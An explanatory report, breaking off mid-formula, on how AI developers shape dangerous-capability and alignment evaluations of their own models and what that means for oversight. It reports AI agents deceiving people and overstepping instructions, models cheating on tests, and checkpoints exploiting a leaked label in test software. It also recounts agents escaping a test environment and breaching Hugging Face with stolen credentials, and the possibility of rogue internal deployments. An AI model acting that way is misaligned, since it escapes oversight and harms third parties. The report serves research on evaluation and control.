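# How AI developers shape the risk research done on their own models, and what that means for oversight

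## What risk research on AI models consists of and what it needs from the developer

Risk research on AI models is the study of whether a model could do serious harm, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon, breaking into computer systems, or acting against the wishes of the people who run it. Most of it concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. A few companies train these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The company that trains a model is its developer and holds its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that make up the model. Until release, nobody else can run the model without the developer's permission. Overseers, meaning regulators, courts, legislatures and anyone else who must judge a model's risk without controlling the tests, therefore depend heavily on research that the developer carried out or allowed.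 A few jurisdictions have begun to require parts of this work by law, but most of it is still voluntary, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a review with contributions from over 100 experts.

### How an evaluation works

The standard tool is the evaluation, a defined test with tasks, a set-up and a scoring rule. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fairly simple one called TroubleshootingBench, which covers laboratory biology. A system card is the document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and their results. For TroubleshootingBench, scientists with PhDs wrote out procedures that they had used in the lab. They had to alter several steps of any published procedure so that a model could not simply recall it. For each procedure, they made up three mishaps, such as a badly homogenised sample,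 and described the failed result. The model has to work out what went wrong and answer in its own words. After review by other experts, the test had 156 questions on 52 procedures.

Twelve PhD scientists sat the same test to provide a baseline for comparison. OpenAI set its threshold at the group's 80th percentile, a score of 36.4%. With 12 people, that is close to the third-best result, so the threshold depends on very few people. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 48.44%.

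OpenAI also reports a figure of 63.46%, which credits the model for questions it declined to answer fully on safety grounds, so that refusals aren't mistaken for ignorance. On another of OpenAI's biology tests, with 60 multiple-choice questions, whether Astra crossed the 80% threshold depended only on the scoring rule. It scored 63.33% by the plain count and 90% after the adjustment.

A reader can infer from the 48% that Astra diagnoses faults in unfamiliar laboratory work, from a written description, better than most of the specialists who took the test. This does not show that a novice with Astra could make a pathogen. The questions are a proxy for one obstacle, the know-how that people normally pick up by doing the work, and OpenAI treats the threshold as indicative only. The general result also has support from outside OpenAI. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* by the AI Security Institute,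 a British government body that tests models, also puts them ahead of PhD-level experts at laboratory troubleshooting. The institute makes its comparisons in much the same way, and the expert baseline on its biology question set is 38%, which suggests that such questions are hard even for people in the field.

### Ability, inclination and safeguards

TroubleshootingBench is a dangerous-capability evaluation, so it measures what a model can do, not whether the model would do harm of its own accord. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) made this distinction a basis for the field and proposed a rule of thumb to connect the two questions. Under this rule, developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues goals of its own. The developer then needs strong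 evidence against both assumptions before releasing the model. Capability tests therefore estimate the most harm a model could do, and the remaining tests assess how likely that harm is.

In tests of inclination, researchers give a model a job and some opportunity to misbehave, then count how often it does. OpenAI ran Astra through a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks that its own staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A model may recognise any such test and behave differently because of it, which OpenAI lists among the limits of its own test. When METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI agents can do without supervision, assessed four developers in early 2026, it gave little weight to standard tests of inclination and relied more on incidents that had actually happened (*Progress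 Report*, 2026).

Safeguard tests measure how well a model's refusal training and the filters around it work. In one OpenAI test, an automated attacker converses with the model and changes tactics after each reply. The model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of *n* attempts. This is a strict standard. If the attempts are independent and the model withstands each with probability *p*, it withstands all of them with probability *pⁿ*, which is about 37% when *p* = 0.99 and *n* = 100. OpenAI ran this test without its production filters, so the result covers only one layer of the product's protection.

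SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* shows that a model's safeguards can hide a strong ability to do dangerous tasks. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic biological risks, asked the model to design genetic sequences that would evade screening by companies that make DNA to order. The version meant for launch refused outright. A version without refusal training set a record on the task and reliably found a known method that beats one commercial screening algorithm, although the method would be inconvenient for a criminal to use. Someone with access only to the launch version would have seen the refusal but not learned what the model could do. After release, SecureBio also tested the safeguards more broadly and found that the model refused 66% of high-risk biological prompts, compared with over 90% for the best models.

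### What only the developer holds

SecureBio could make that comparison because OpenAI supplied a version of the model that customers never get. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes the drawbacks of testing only the public product. Mitigations hide the upper limit of the model's abilities, usage limits can keep testers from running enough trials for a statistically sound result, and any findings come after release. Before release, only the developer has the following.

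| Input | Question it can help to answer |
|---|---|
| Weights | Does the model have abilities or habits that no prompt has brought out? |
| Checkpoints (saved versions from different points in training) | When did an ability appear, and is the version under test the one customers will get? |
| Versions without mitigations | Is the model unable to do the task, or unwilling? |
| Raw chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before it answers) | Did the model fail on purpose, or succeed by cheating? |
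| Internal incident records | What have models already done wrong in ordinary work? |
| Usage data | What do people use the model for, and how often does it go wrong? |
| Unreleased models | What can the systems do that only the developer's staff use so far? |

Access to a model's weights allows the widest range of research. With this white-box access, even if only through a secure connection to the developer's servers, researchers can read the model's internal activity and retrain it on their own data. With black-box access they see only inputs and outputs, and they can't test everything a user might type. Charnock and colleagues add that black-box methods have a poor record at finding backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only after a particular trigger.

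Researchers who test a checkpoint also need to know whether it represents the version that will be released. SecureBio had several checkpoints of GPT-5.6 Sol and reported on one, relying on a statement that it represented the launch version. Outsiders have to take such a statement on trust before release.

METR's work on GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, most clearly shows the value of the chain of thought, which developers often hide from customers. METR had an AI system review this text. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the review found that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose but had cheated in many cases. Transcripts can also expose faults in a test. In one of OpenAI's protein tests, the model had to identify which of five candidate molecules bind to a target, without knowing how many did. OpenAI's staff found from the transcripts that some interim checkpoints had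 worked out the number from a label containing "single_true" in the test's software.

Incident records and usage data provide evidence of how models behave outside tests. METR's 2026 assessment drew on incidents that developers had reported to it privately, public incidents, and cheating in METR's own tasks. It concluded that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish, or to appear to have finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain lasting power. Usage data would show an overseer how common a failure is, which test scores often cannot. For example, OpenAI builds some of its safety tests from real conversations but picks difficult ones, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

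Unreleased models belong on the list because a developer's staff may use a model long before customers do. The January 2025 essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued for better monitoring of such internal use and more openness about models the public cannot see. A year later, METR assessed the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It judged that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. METR could not have supported a conclusion that broad by testing only released products.

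A developer can also answer questions without handing anything over. OpenAI's answers to a checklist on GPT-5 made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading, but they are a different sort of evidence from a result METR could check itself. Documents have limits too. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, says that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors primarily need to talk to staff (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, 2026).

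Developers have good reasons to be careful about what they share with evaluators. A model without refusal training could help a dishonest evaluator carry out a cyberattack, and the numerical detail in a model's outputs can reveal trade secrets such as its size. Evaluators who work for several developers might carry know-how from one to another. Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Charnock and colleagues think that technical safeguards and practices from other industries, such as temporary accounts and on-site reading rooms, can probably contain these risks.

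### Who does the research

The developer's own teams do the largest share of this research. They know how the model was made and can use every input in the table, and for that reason Shevlane and colleagues considered these teams' work irreplaceable. Several of those authors worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, but the point about access still seems right. Shevlane and colleagues also suggested that safety evaluators should be independent of the teams that build the models and report directly to the organisation's leaders.

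Outside evaluators such as SecureBio and METR work by agreement with the developer. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations and risk assessments, although developers give it free use of their models. Some of this work involves no testing. In March 2026, for example, METR read the unredacted text of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 and published a review of it (METR, 2026). Embedded evaluators work inside the developer for a time, as one METR researcher did for three weeks at Anthropic. OpenAI has begun its own pilot, but it is apparently much narrower than the "employee level" access its chief executive had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

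Government institutes make up a third group. One is Britain's AI Security Institute, whose *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) refers to two years of government-led testing in areas such as cyber security, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour and safeguards.

Everyone else has ordinary customer access, plus whatever weights a developer chooses to publish. METR tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen in 2025 with no company involvement. Customer access is enough for some revealing experiments. In a study Krywko describes, the nonprofit Transluce kept the tasks the same and varied only who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but answers tended to be more cautious when the user appeared to work for an AI developer. If that carries over to internal tests, a developer's staff may see slightly better behaviour than the public does.

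All these arrangements are recent. In March 2023 METR, then a project called ARC Evals within the Alignment Research Center, published some of the first outside tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. That July seven companies gave the White House a voluntary commitment to internal and external testing before release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records that a developer piloted the first safety framework in September 2023. A safety framework is a published policy on which risks a developer tracks and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. Testing still centred on one model at a time, usually just before release. In November 2025 METR announced a plan, set out in its *Progress Report* (2025), to assess each developer as a whole instead. The first such assessment ran from February to March 2026 and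 a second from August to October.

### From question to finding

Risk research on an AI model requires someone to decide which risk to study, how to test for it, who gets access to the model and whether to publish the result. The developer can make each of these decisions, though it does not always do so. The biology tests for GPT-6 Astra are an example of how these decisions work in practice.

OpenAI's safety framework determines which dangers the company looks for and how severe an ability must be to count. For the most severe level in biology, OpenAI introduced three new tests with Astra, retired two older ones and set the pass marks. In one of the new tests, the model must predict how mutations change the function of a human protein. Astra scored 0.40 on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction, below the pass mark of 0.60. OpenAI chose that pass mark after internal discussion and a survey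 of 14 outside experts, and conceded that setting one is difficult.

OpenAI then let SecureBio test the model, gave it pre-release versions with and without refusal training, and switched off the filters for the ability tests. Another developer, or OpenAI at another time, could have offered less. The system card contains OpenAI's summary of SecureBio's findings. For the earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio published its own report and kept control of its methods, taking only suggestions from OpenAI on how to bring out the model's full ability. OpenAI can still edit the newer model's card. Within three weeks of publishing it, the company had added caveats to the alignment section and corrected scores on a health test that it had misconfigured.

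## How developers decide which risks their own teams study

A developer's managers make most of the choices that shape its internal risk research before any outsider sees the model. They decide which dangers the safety framework covers and which scenarios represent each danger. They also control the staff, computers, timetable and release of results. Any of these decisions can prevent a team from finding a risk, even when everyone involved is trying to find the truth.

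### Which risks a framework tracks

OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), gives three risks a formal status: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. To qualify, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm must be either sudden or irreversible. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

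A risk must be measurable for a threshold to be useful, since otherwise nobody can tell when a model crosses it. But this requirement can keep a real danger off the list because no good test for it exists, and then few people have a reason to build one. OpenAI partly addresses this through research categories, announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, which include long-running autonomous work, deliberate underperformance in tests, and nuclear and radiological weapons. Staff can study these, but no threshold obliges the company to act on what they find.

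Other developers draw up different lists. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current in December. The table shows Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* as it stood in September 2025.

| Risk | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Two thresholds | Tracked |
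| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research category | No threshold | Tracked |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | No threshold | Tracked |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Tracked | Threshold | Tracked |
| Models acting against human wishes | Research categories | Threshold | Exploratory approach |
| Manipulation of people | Dropped in 2025 | No threshold | Tracked |

A company may be working on a risk even where the table shows a gap. Anthropic limits its policy to the catastrophic risks it gives top priority and deals with other concerns through its rules for users and its research on social effects. But without a threshold, no test result obliges the company to act under the policy, and a team has a weaker claim on time and money for the tests.

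OpenAI put persuasion on its list in 2023 and removed it in April 2025. The company said it would instead handle the risk through its rules for model behavior, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as covert influence campaigns. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework, so two developers with similar products had moved in opposite directions.

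OpenAI's alternatives mostly work after release. Investigators can catch a group that uses ChatGPT to run fake accounts, and they may learn a lot about its methods. But they can't tell from such cases how far a new model could shift someone's opinions over weeks of ordinary conversation. Researchers could at least try to estimate that with a test before release. OpenAI has since returned to the subject in a separate framework, published in May 2026 to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union, which covers harmful manipulation and loss of control (OpenAI, 2026). The company still bases how it defines and manages the most serious risks on the older framework.

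### The scenarios behind each risk

A category such as biological weapons is too broad to test, so researchers need a scenario that specifies who is trying to do what, and with which resources. Anthropic's policy contains two such scenarios for chemical and biological weapons. In one, a model significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known type of weapon. In the other, a well-funded team wants to develop a new weapon capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. The model replaces a world-leading specialist whom the team would otherwise have to recruit from a pool of perhaps a few hundred.

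A trained virologist working alone on a small budget fits neither description neatly. If a team recruits undergraduates for its experiments, it will not learn how much the model helps such a virologist. The team may reasonably consider this case less important, but it cannot confirm that from these experiments.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is narrower in practice than its name suggests. The policy lists energy, robotics, weapons development and AI as fields in which very fast progress could threaten international security. For now, Anthropic evaluates models only on AI research, because they are probably strongest there and their ability is easier to assess. These evaluations cannot show whether a model would greatly speed up a weapons programme.

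Even within AI research, the definition of the threshold matters. Anthropic considers it crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to lead to still faster progress. Progress has doubled in speed when the effective scale of AI systems grows as much in one year as it normally would in two, so a normal yearly growth factor of *g* becomes *g*². In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, so *g* is 9 and the doubled rate is 81.

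The new rate of progress has to be double what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. Suppose growth was ninefold a year in the past, would have slowed to threefold without AI, and stays at ninefold because AI does much of the research. AI has then doubled the rate of progress, since two years of threefold growth (3² = 9) now happen in one, yet Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed. It settled this point in a July 2026 revision, reasoning that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement and that steady progress suggests the trend will continue.

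That definition is defensible, but it leaves out a developer that already depends on AI for half its progress, and an overseer might care a great deal about that case. The threshold also affects when Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a risk report. A review is required if the report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold. For other reports, the policy requires one only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps to oversee the company, asks for it. Interest in how much AI speeds up development does not depend on the threshold. In November 2026, NPR reported that an outside assessment of this speedup at Anthropic had caused concern in the field.

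Developers' safety frameworks specify risk scenarios more firmly than the tests for them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique of the 2025 version, points out that the framework contains almost nothing about the evaluations. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance, because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. It now requires staff to argue that a model is far enough from each threshold. This lets researchers replace a bad test quickly, but the same organisation chooses the test and judges the result, with fewer prior written commitments to be held to.

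### Staff and computing power

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do.

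OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had focused its monitoring on models in internal use and on its most advanced runs of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. It considered these the most dangerous and did not monitor some other runs in which models could use tools. This was a sensible way to set priorities with limited resources, but it was circular, because OpenAI used its estimate of each model's ability to decide what to monitor, and monitoring was one of the main ways to find out that an estimate was wrong.

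The replacement system is much broader. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text it produces at each step, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI requires this system for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The requirement would not cover a weaker model with an unexpected ability.

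OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. That is less than a fifth of the company's total computing power, but enough to make coverage expensive. After the break-in, the company gave safety work some priority. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, put its largest planned run on hold, and moved safety and alignment research to the new secure systems first. In mid-August, many other projects were still waiting.

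Developers can also set a minimum for testing effort in advance. Anthropic's original policy gave a figure of 1% of computing power for elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability in a test. In October 2024 the company replaced this with a general requirement to match the effort a real attacker would make, because specific methods can go out of date. The new standard relates more closely to the actual risk, but an outsider would find it harder to check than a percentage.

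How a developer organises its staff also affects what they can discover. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denies this, and told Constantin (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026) that the team still exists and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Both sides agree that senior staff are now responsible for separate subjects, and nobody appears to have lost a job.

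Specialists may study their own subject more thoroughly under this arrangement, but a risk that spans several subjects could end up with no team responsible for it. The Hugging Face break-in is a plausible example. It combined skill at hacking with a willingness to ignore limits, and a team that tested only one of these might have missed the problem. Whether OpenAI now has such a gap depends on how closely the leaders work together under Jain, which outsiders cannot see.

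### Deadlines

Anthropic has given unusually direct evidence of how deadlines affect internal research. Its first policy called for a full round of testing every three months. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that one round had finished three days late, and that the extra time had let staff improve their elicitation and produce better evaluations. Some tests still lacked basic techniques, such as keeping the best of several attempts by the model or asking it to reason in writing before answering.

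When a team skips these steps, its score may be a lower limit on what the model can do. The researchers can't tell whether the model lacks an ability or would show it if they put in a little more effort. Anthropic thought the risk of a large underestimate was low, but it found that the three-month cycle had pushed teams to test frequently rather than test more thoroughly and improve their methods. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months of accumulated improvements after initial training, or a fourfold increase in effective computing power.

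With a longer interval, however, a new ability can go unnoticed until the next round. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, with additional analyses in between for some models. If it uses a model internally that poses much greater risks of misalignment or automated research than earlier ones, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. But the 30 days begin when Anthropic determines that the model poses such risks, so a slow assessment delays the deadline.

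OpenAI's work on Astra suggests how long a difficult judgement can take. On August 7, 2026, after several days of tests, the company disclosed that it could not rule out a critical level of cyber ability. It took until September 1 to gather more evidence and conclude that Astra had reached that level. A team with a launch date in the first half of August would have had to decide with only the initial doubt to go on. Some questions, such as how a model affects its users over a year, take longer than any such schedule allows.

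### Approval before publication

Anthropic's policy specifies who approves its risk reports, in which the company makes its case about how much danger its models pose. Staff experts draft each report and ask colleagues, and usually trusted outsiders, to criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with the model. They normally inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards, but both bodies must approve the report if the decision relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models create much of the same risk anyway.

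Anthropic can cut material from the public version to protect trade secrets, privacy or public safety, or to meet legal obligations. Since July 2026, its policy has required it to acknowledge each cut. At least 200 employees receive the full text, which would make it difficult to hide a serious finding from the rest of the company. Before July, all staff with ordinary clearance received the full text. Anthropic narrowed the group because some of the information is highly sensitive and the company is growing.

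These rules apply to risk reports, not to research papers in general. Much less is public about how developers approve papers. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Although an approval process like this doesn't prevent discoveries, it can influence what a team studies, because researchers who want to publish may avoid subjects they expect managers to block.

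Wired reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do, and that this had contributed to at least two departures from its economic research team. One of the economists who left wrote to colleagues that the team was being pulled between rigorous analysis and advocacy for the company. OpenAI's chief strategy officer told staff that the company should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects, because it was putting the technology into the world itself. That is a reason to do more than research, but not to keep any particular finding internal.

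In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a breach of trust. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The company did not give details.

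The researchers dispute this. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators, including METR, that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. He wrote that OpenAI had told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

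Outsiders cannot settle this dispute without knowing what the three shared and which rules applied. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting secrets, including information that could help an attacker. But the effect on other staff depends only partly on who is right. The researchers fear that the company's messages about the dismissals have discouraged open disagreement about safety. If employees can't tell which conversations with an evaluator are acceptable, some will probably say less than the rules allow.

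### What the published research covers

The combined result of these choices should be visible in what developers publish. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written by researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI or at six American universities. Strauss and colleagues used keywords and then an OpenAI model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities. The model also sorted these papers into eight subjects by title and abstract.

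Of these subjects, the companies' safety research concentrated on testing and alignment (getting models to behave as people intend). To find work on risks in everyday use, Strauss and colleagues searched all the generative AI papers for terms related to particular areas. They credited each institution in proportion to its share of a paper's authors, which produced these counts for some of the areas.

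| Area | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| Accuracy, including invented facts | 28 | 24 |
| Persuasion, flattery, addiction and related behaviour | 16 | 6 |

Together, the areas searched made up only 4% of the companies' papers. Strauss and colleagues attribute the gap largely to commercial incentives, since a company has little reason to publicise harm from its own products. They also blame a school of thought that prioritises unlikely but catastrophic dangers.

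The counts usefully describe what the companies study, but they are weak evidence of motive. The universities, which do not sell these models, devoted only 6% of their papers to the same areas. Safety made up 16% of the companies' research and 12% of the universities'. One likely reason for the universities' low 6% figure is that they lack data on how people use the models, as Strauss and colleagues stress. In that case, the companies' control of data would matter even if commercial motives did not affect their choice of subjects.

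The method also leaves out system cards, and therefore many risk tests, as well as papers that appeared only on Meta's website. A keyword search can miss a relevant paper that uses different words. Most importantly, a count of publications doesn't show whether a missing study was never done or was done and kept private by a company. Strauss and colleagues found a steep fall in Google DeepMind's output between 2023 and 2024 and cite the Financial Times report as a possible explanation. But output also fell noticeably at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, so secrecy is unlikely to be the only cause.

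### When developers publish bad news

One night in August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, and the next day it published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It confirmed the finding in September in *Path to Astra*. Given suitable tools and access, the model could find unreported flaws and turn them into working attacks on many well-defended targets, without a human directing the individual steps. Astra was the first OpenAI model to receive the critical rating, which required stronger safeguards.

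Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) deals with the less tangible danger that a model might have harmful tendencies the company has failed to detect. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its models have severe tendencies of this kind across many situations. But if they did, it thinks its precautions would be only "somewhat likely" to contain the catastrophic harm. It also lists the possibilities that models have stronger hidden abilities than it believes and that they recognise tests more often than it believes.

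Both cases count against the idea that developers publish only what flatters them. They are weaker evidence about the findings developers keep internal. A critical cyber rating is bad news for safety, but it also shows customers and investors that the model is exceptionally capable. OpenAI admitted gaps in its monitoring after a break-in at another company, and the break-in would have been hard to keep secret.

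Anthropic's report is better evidence in one respect, because the company had promised to publish such a report every three to six months and so could not quietly skip one with bad results. The company still decides which studies to do and how much detail to include. To estimate how much goes unpublished, an outsider would need a list of the studies each developer started, including the ones it abandoned or kept internal.

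## How the set-up of a test changes what it finds

Even when a developer publishes a study in full, the result depends on how its staff set up the test. They choose a version of the model, a set of tasks, a limit on effort, a scoring rule and a score that counts as alarming. Each choice usually has several reasonable options, and the measured danger can differ greatly between them.

### Which checkpoint

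Developers keep changing a model until shortly before release, so any early test examines an unfinished version. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026. The model had to attack The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over. The earlier checkpoint took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. The newer one succeeded in 6 of 10, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and was also the first model to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

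With ten attempts each, the rise from 3 to 6 could easily be chance. The Cooling Tower result makes a real improvement more likely, and so does a wider comparison in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index. The version that Anthropic released in April was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), compared with about three months for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (1 to 5 months). The early checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5. Epoch AI concluded that sceptics who had argued that Mythos Preview was nothing special weren't necessarily wrong, because their evidence came from the early checkpoint.

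Testing a model early gives its developer time to build safeguards, but if training continues afterwards, the results may understate what the released model can do. Early tests of safeguards can instead overstate the risk, since an early checkpoint may lack refusal training that the released version will have.

### With or without mitigations

As SecureBio found with GPT-5.6 Sol, mitigations can hide what a model can do. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, argued that developers should publish test results both with and without mitigations. Tests without mitigations estimate what an attacker could do after stealing the weights or defeating the safeguards, while tests with mitigations estimate what an ordinary customer could do. If a model is dangerous without its mitigations,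 the developer urgently needs to protect the weights from theft, even if the public version reliably refuses harmful requests.

FAR.AI's demonstration is dated because it used models from 2024, but its method is still instructive. The researchers had no access to versions without mitigations, so they estimated each model's underlying ability from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, which were mild enough that the models almost never refused. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, kept the 39 that a filter classed as unsafe, and measured how often each model complied.

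| Model | Accuracy on chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

Both measures are needed to tell the models apart, because GPT-4o and o1 look the same on accuracy, while o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro look the same on compliance even though Gemini scored far lower on chemistry. GPT-4o's 50% compliance rate comes from only 39 requests, but its standard error of about 8 percentage points is too small to explain the gap between GPT-4o and the other models. Accuracy is weaker evidence of danger, since a model can answer multiple-choice questions about chemistry without being much help in making a weapon. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) summarize *Mind the Mitigation Gap* as a proof of concept, not a formal safety evaluation.

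At the time, developers' reports were hard to compare. Google reported results for Gemini 1.5 only with mitigations, while OpenAI reported results for o1 both with and without them. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its models but didn't state how often that version still refused. Meta described some cybersecurity tests as "without guardrails" although the models kept refusing.

Bowen and colleagues also consider the objection that a developer needs only one sound argument for safety, so if a model can't do the harm, its refusals don't matter. They reply that refusal tests show whether the safeguards will be ready for a more capable successor. This seems a good reason to run the tests, but a weaker reason to let them delay a harmless model. Another objection is that a version without refusals may not exist until somebody trains it, which creates one more dangerous model that could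 be stolen. Bowen and colleagues think strict access controls can deal with that risk. OpenAI, at least, has moved in their direction by giving METR both the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version.

### How hard the testers try

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff begin elicitation with a small set of practice tasks. They choose a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and returns the results, and fix failures unrelated to ability. They then run the model on a larger, separate set of tasks, because otherwise they could tune the set-up to the tasks used to measure the model.

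Elicitation can affect the score more than the choice of model does. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers report AI capabilities, cites METR experiments from 2024 in which differences in elicitation outweighed differences between model versions on certain tasks. It argues that a claim about a model's ability is really about a testing configuration unless it describes the elicitation.

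In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a more recent study from UK AISI, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models up to 999 chances to submit an answer to each task. Compared with the first submission alone, this raised the success rate by about 6 percentage points on FrontierMath (difficult mathematics problems), 14 on SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering tasks) and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields). The researchers used only simple, general techniques, so someone who adapted the set-up to a particular task could probably get better results.

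In half of the runs, the model received feedback after each submission on whether its answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, further attempts raised the score by 25 points with this feedback and by 9 without it. Such feedback could be realistic in a cybersecurity test but exaggerate the danger in a biology test. A hacker can usually see at once whether an attack has worked, but someone who grows a virus on a model's advice may wait days for an ambiguous result.

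McFadyen and colleagues also counted a task as solved if any submission was correct, even if the model could not identify which one. When they scored only the first or the last submission in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most of the tests. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A user without medical knowledge could not pick out the good answer.

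### Which tasks

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, shows how much can depend on a few tasks. METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, mostly by paying professionals to do it. It then runs the model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the model's chance of success on a task that takes a human *t* hours is

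*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

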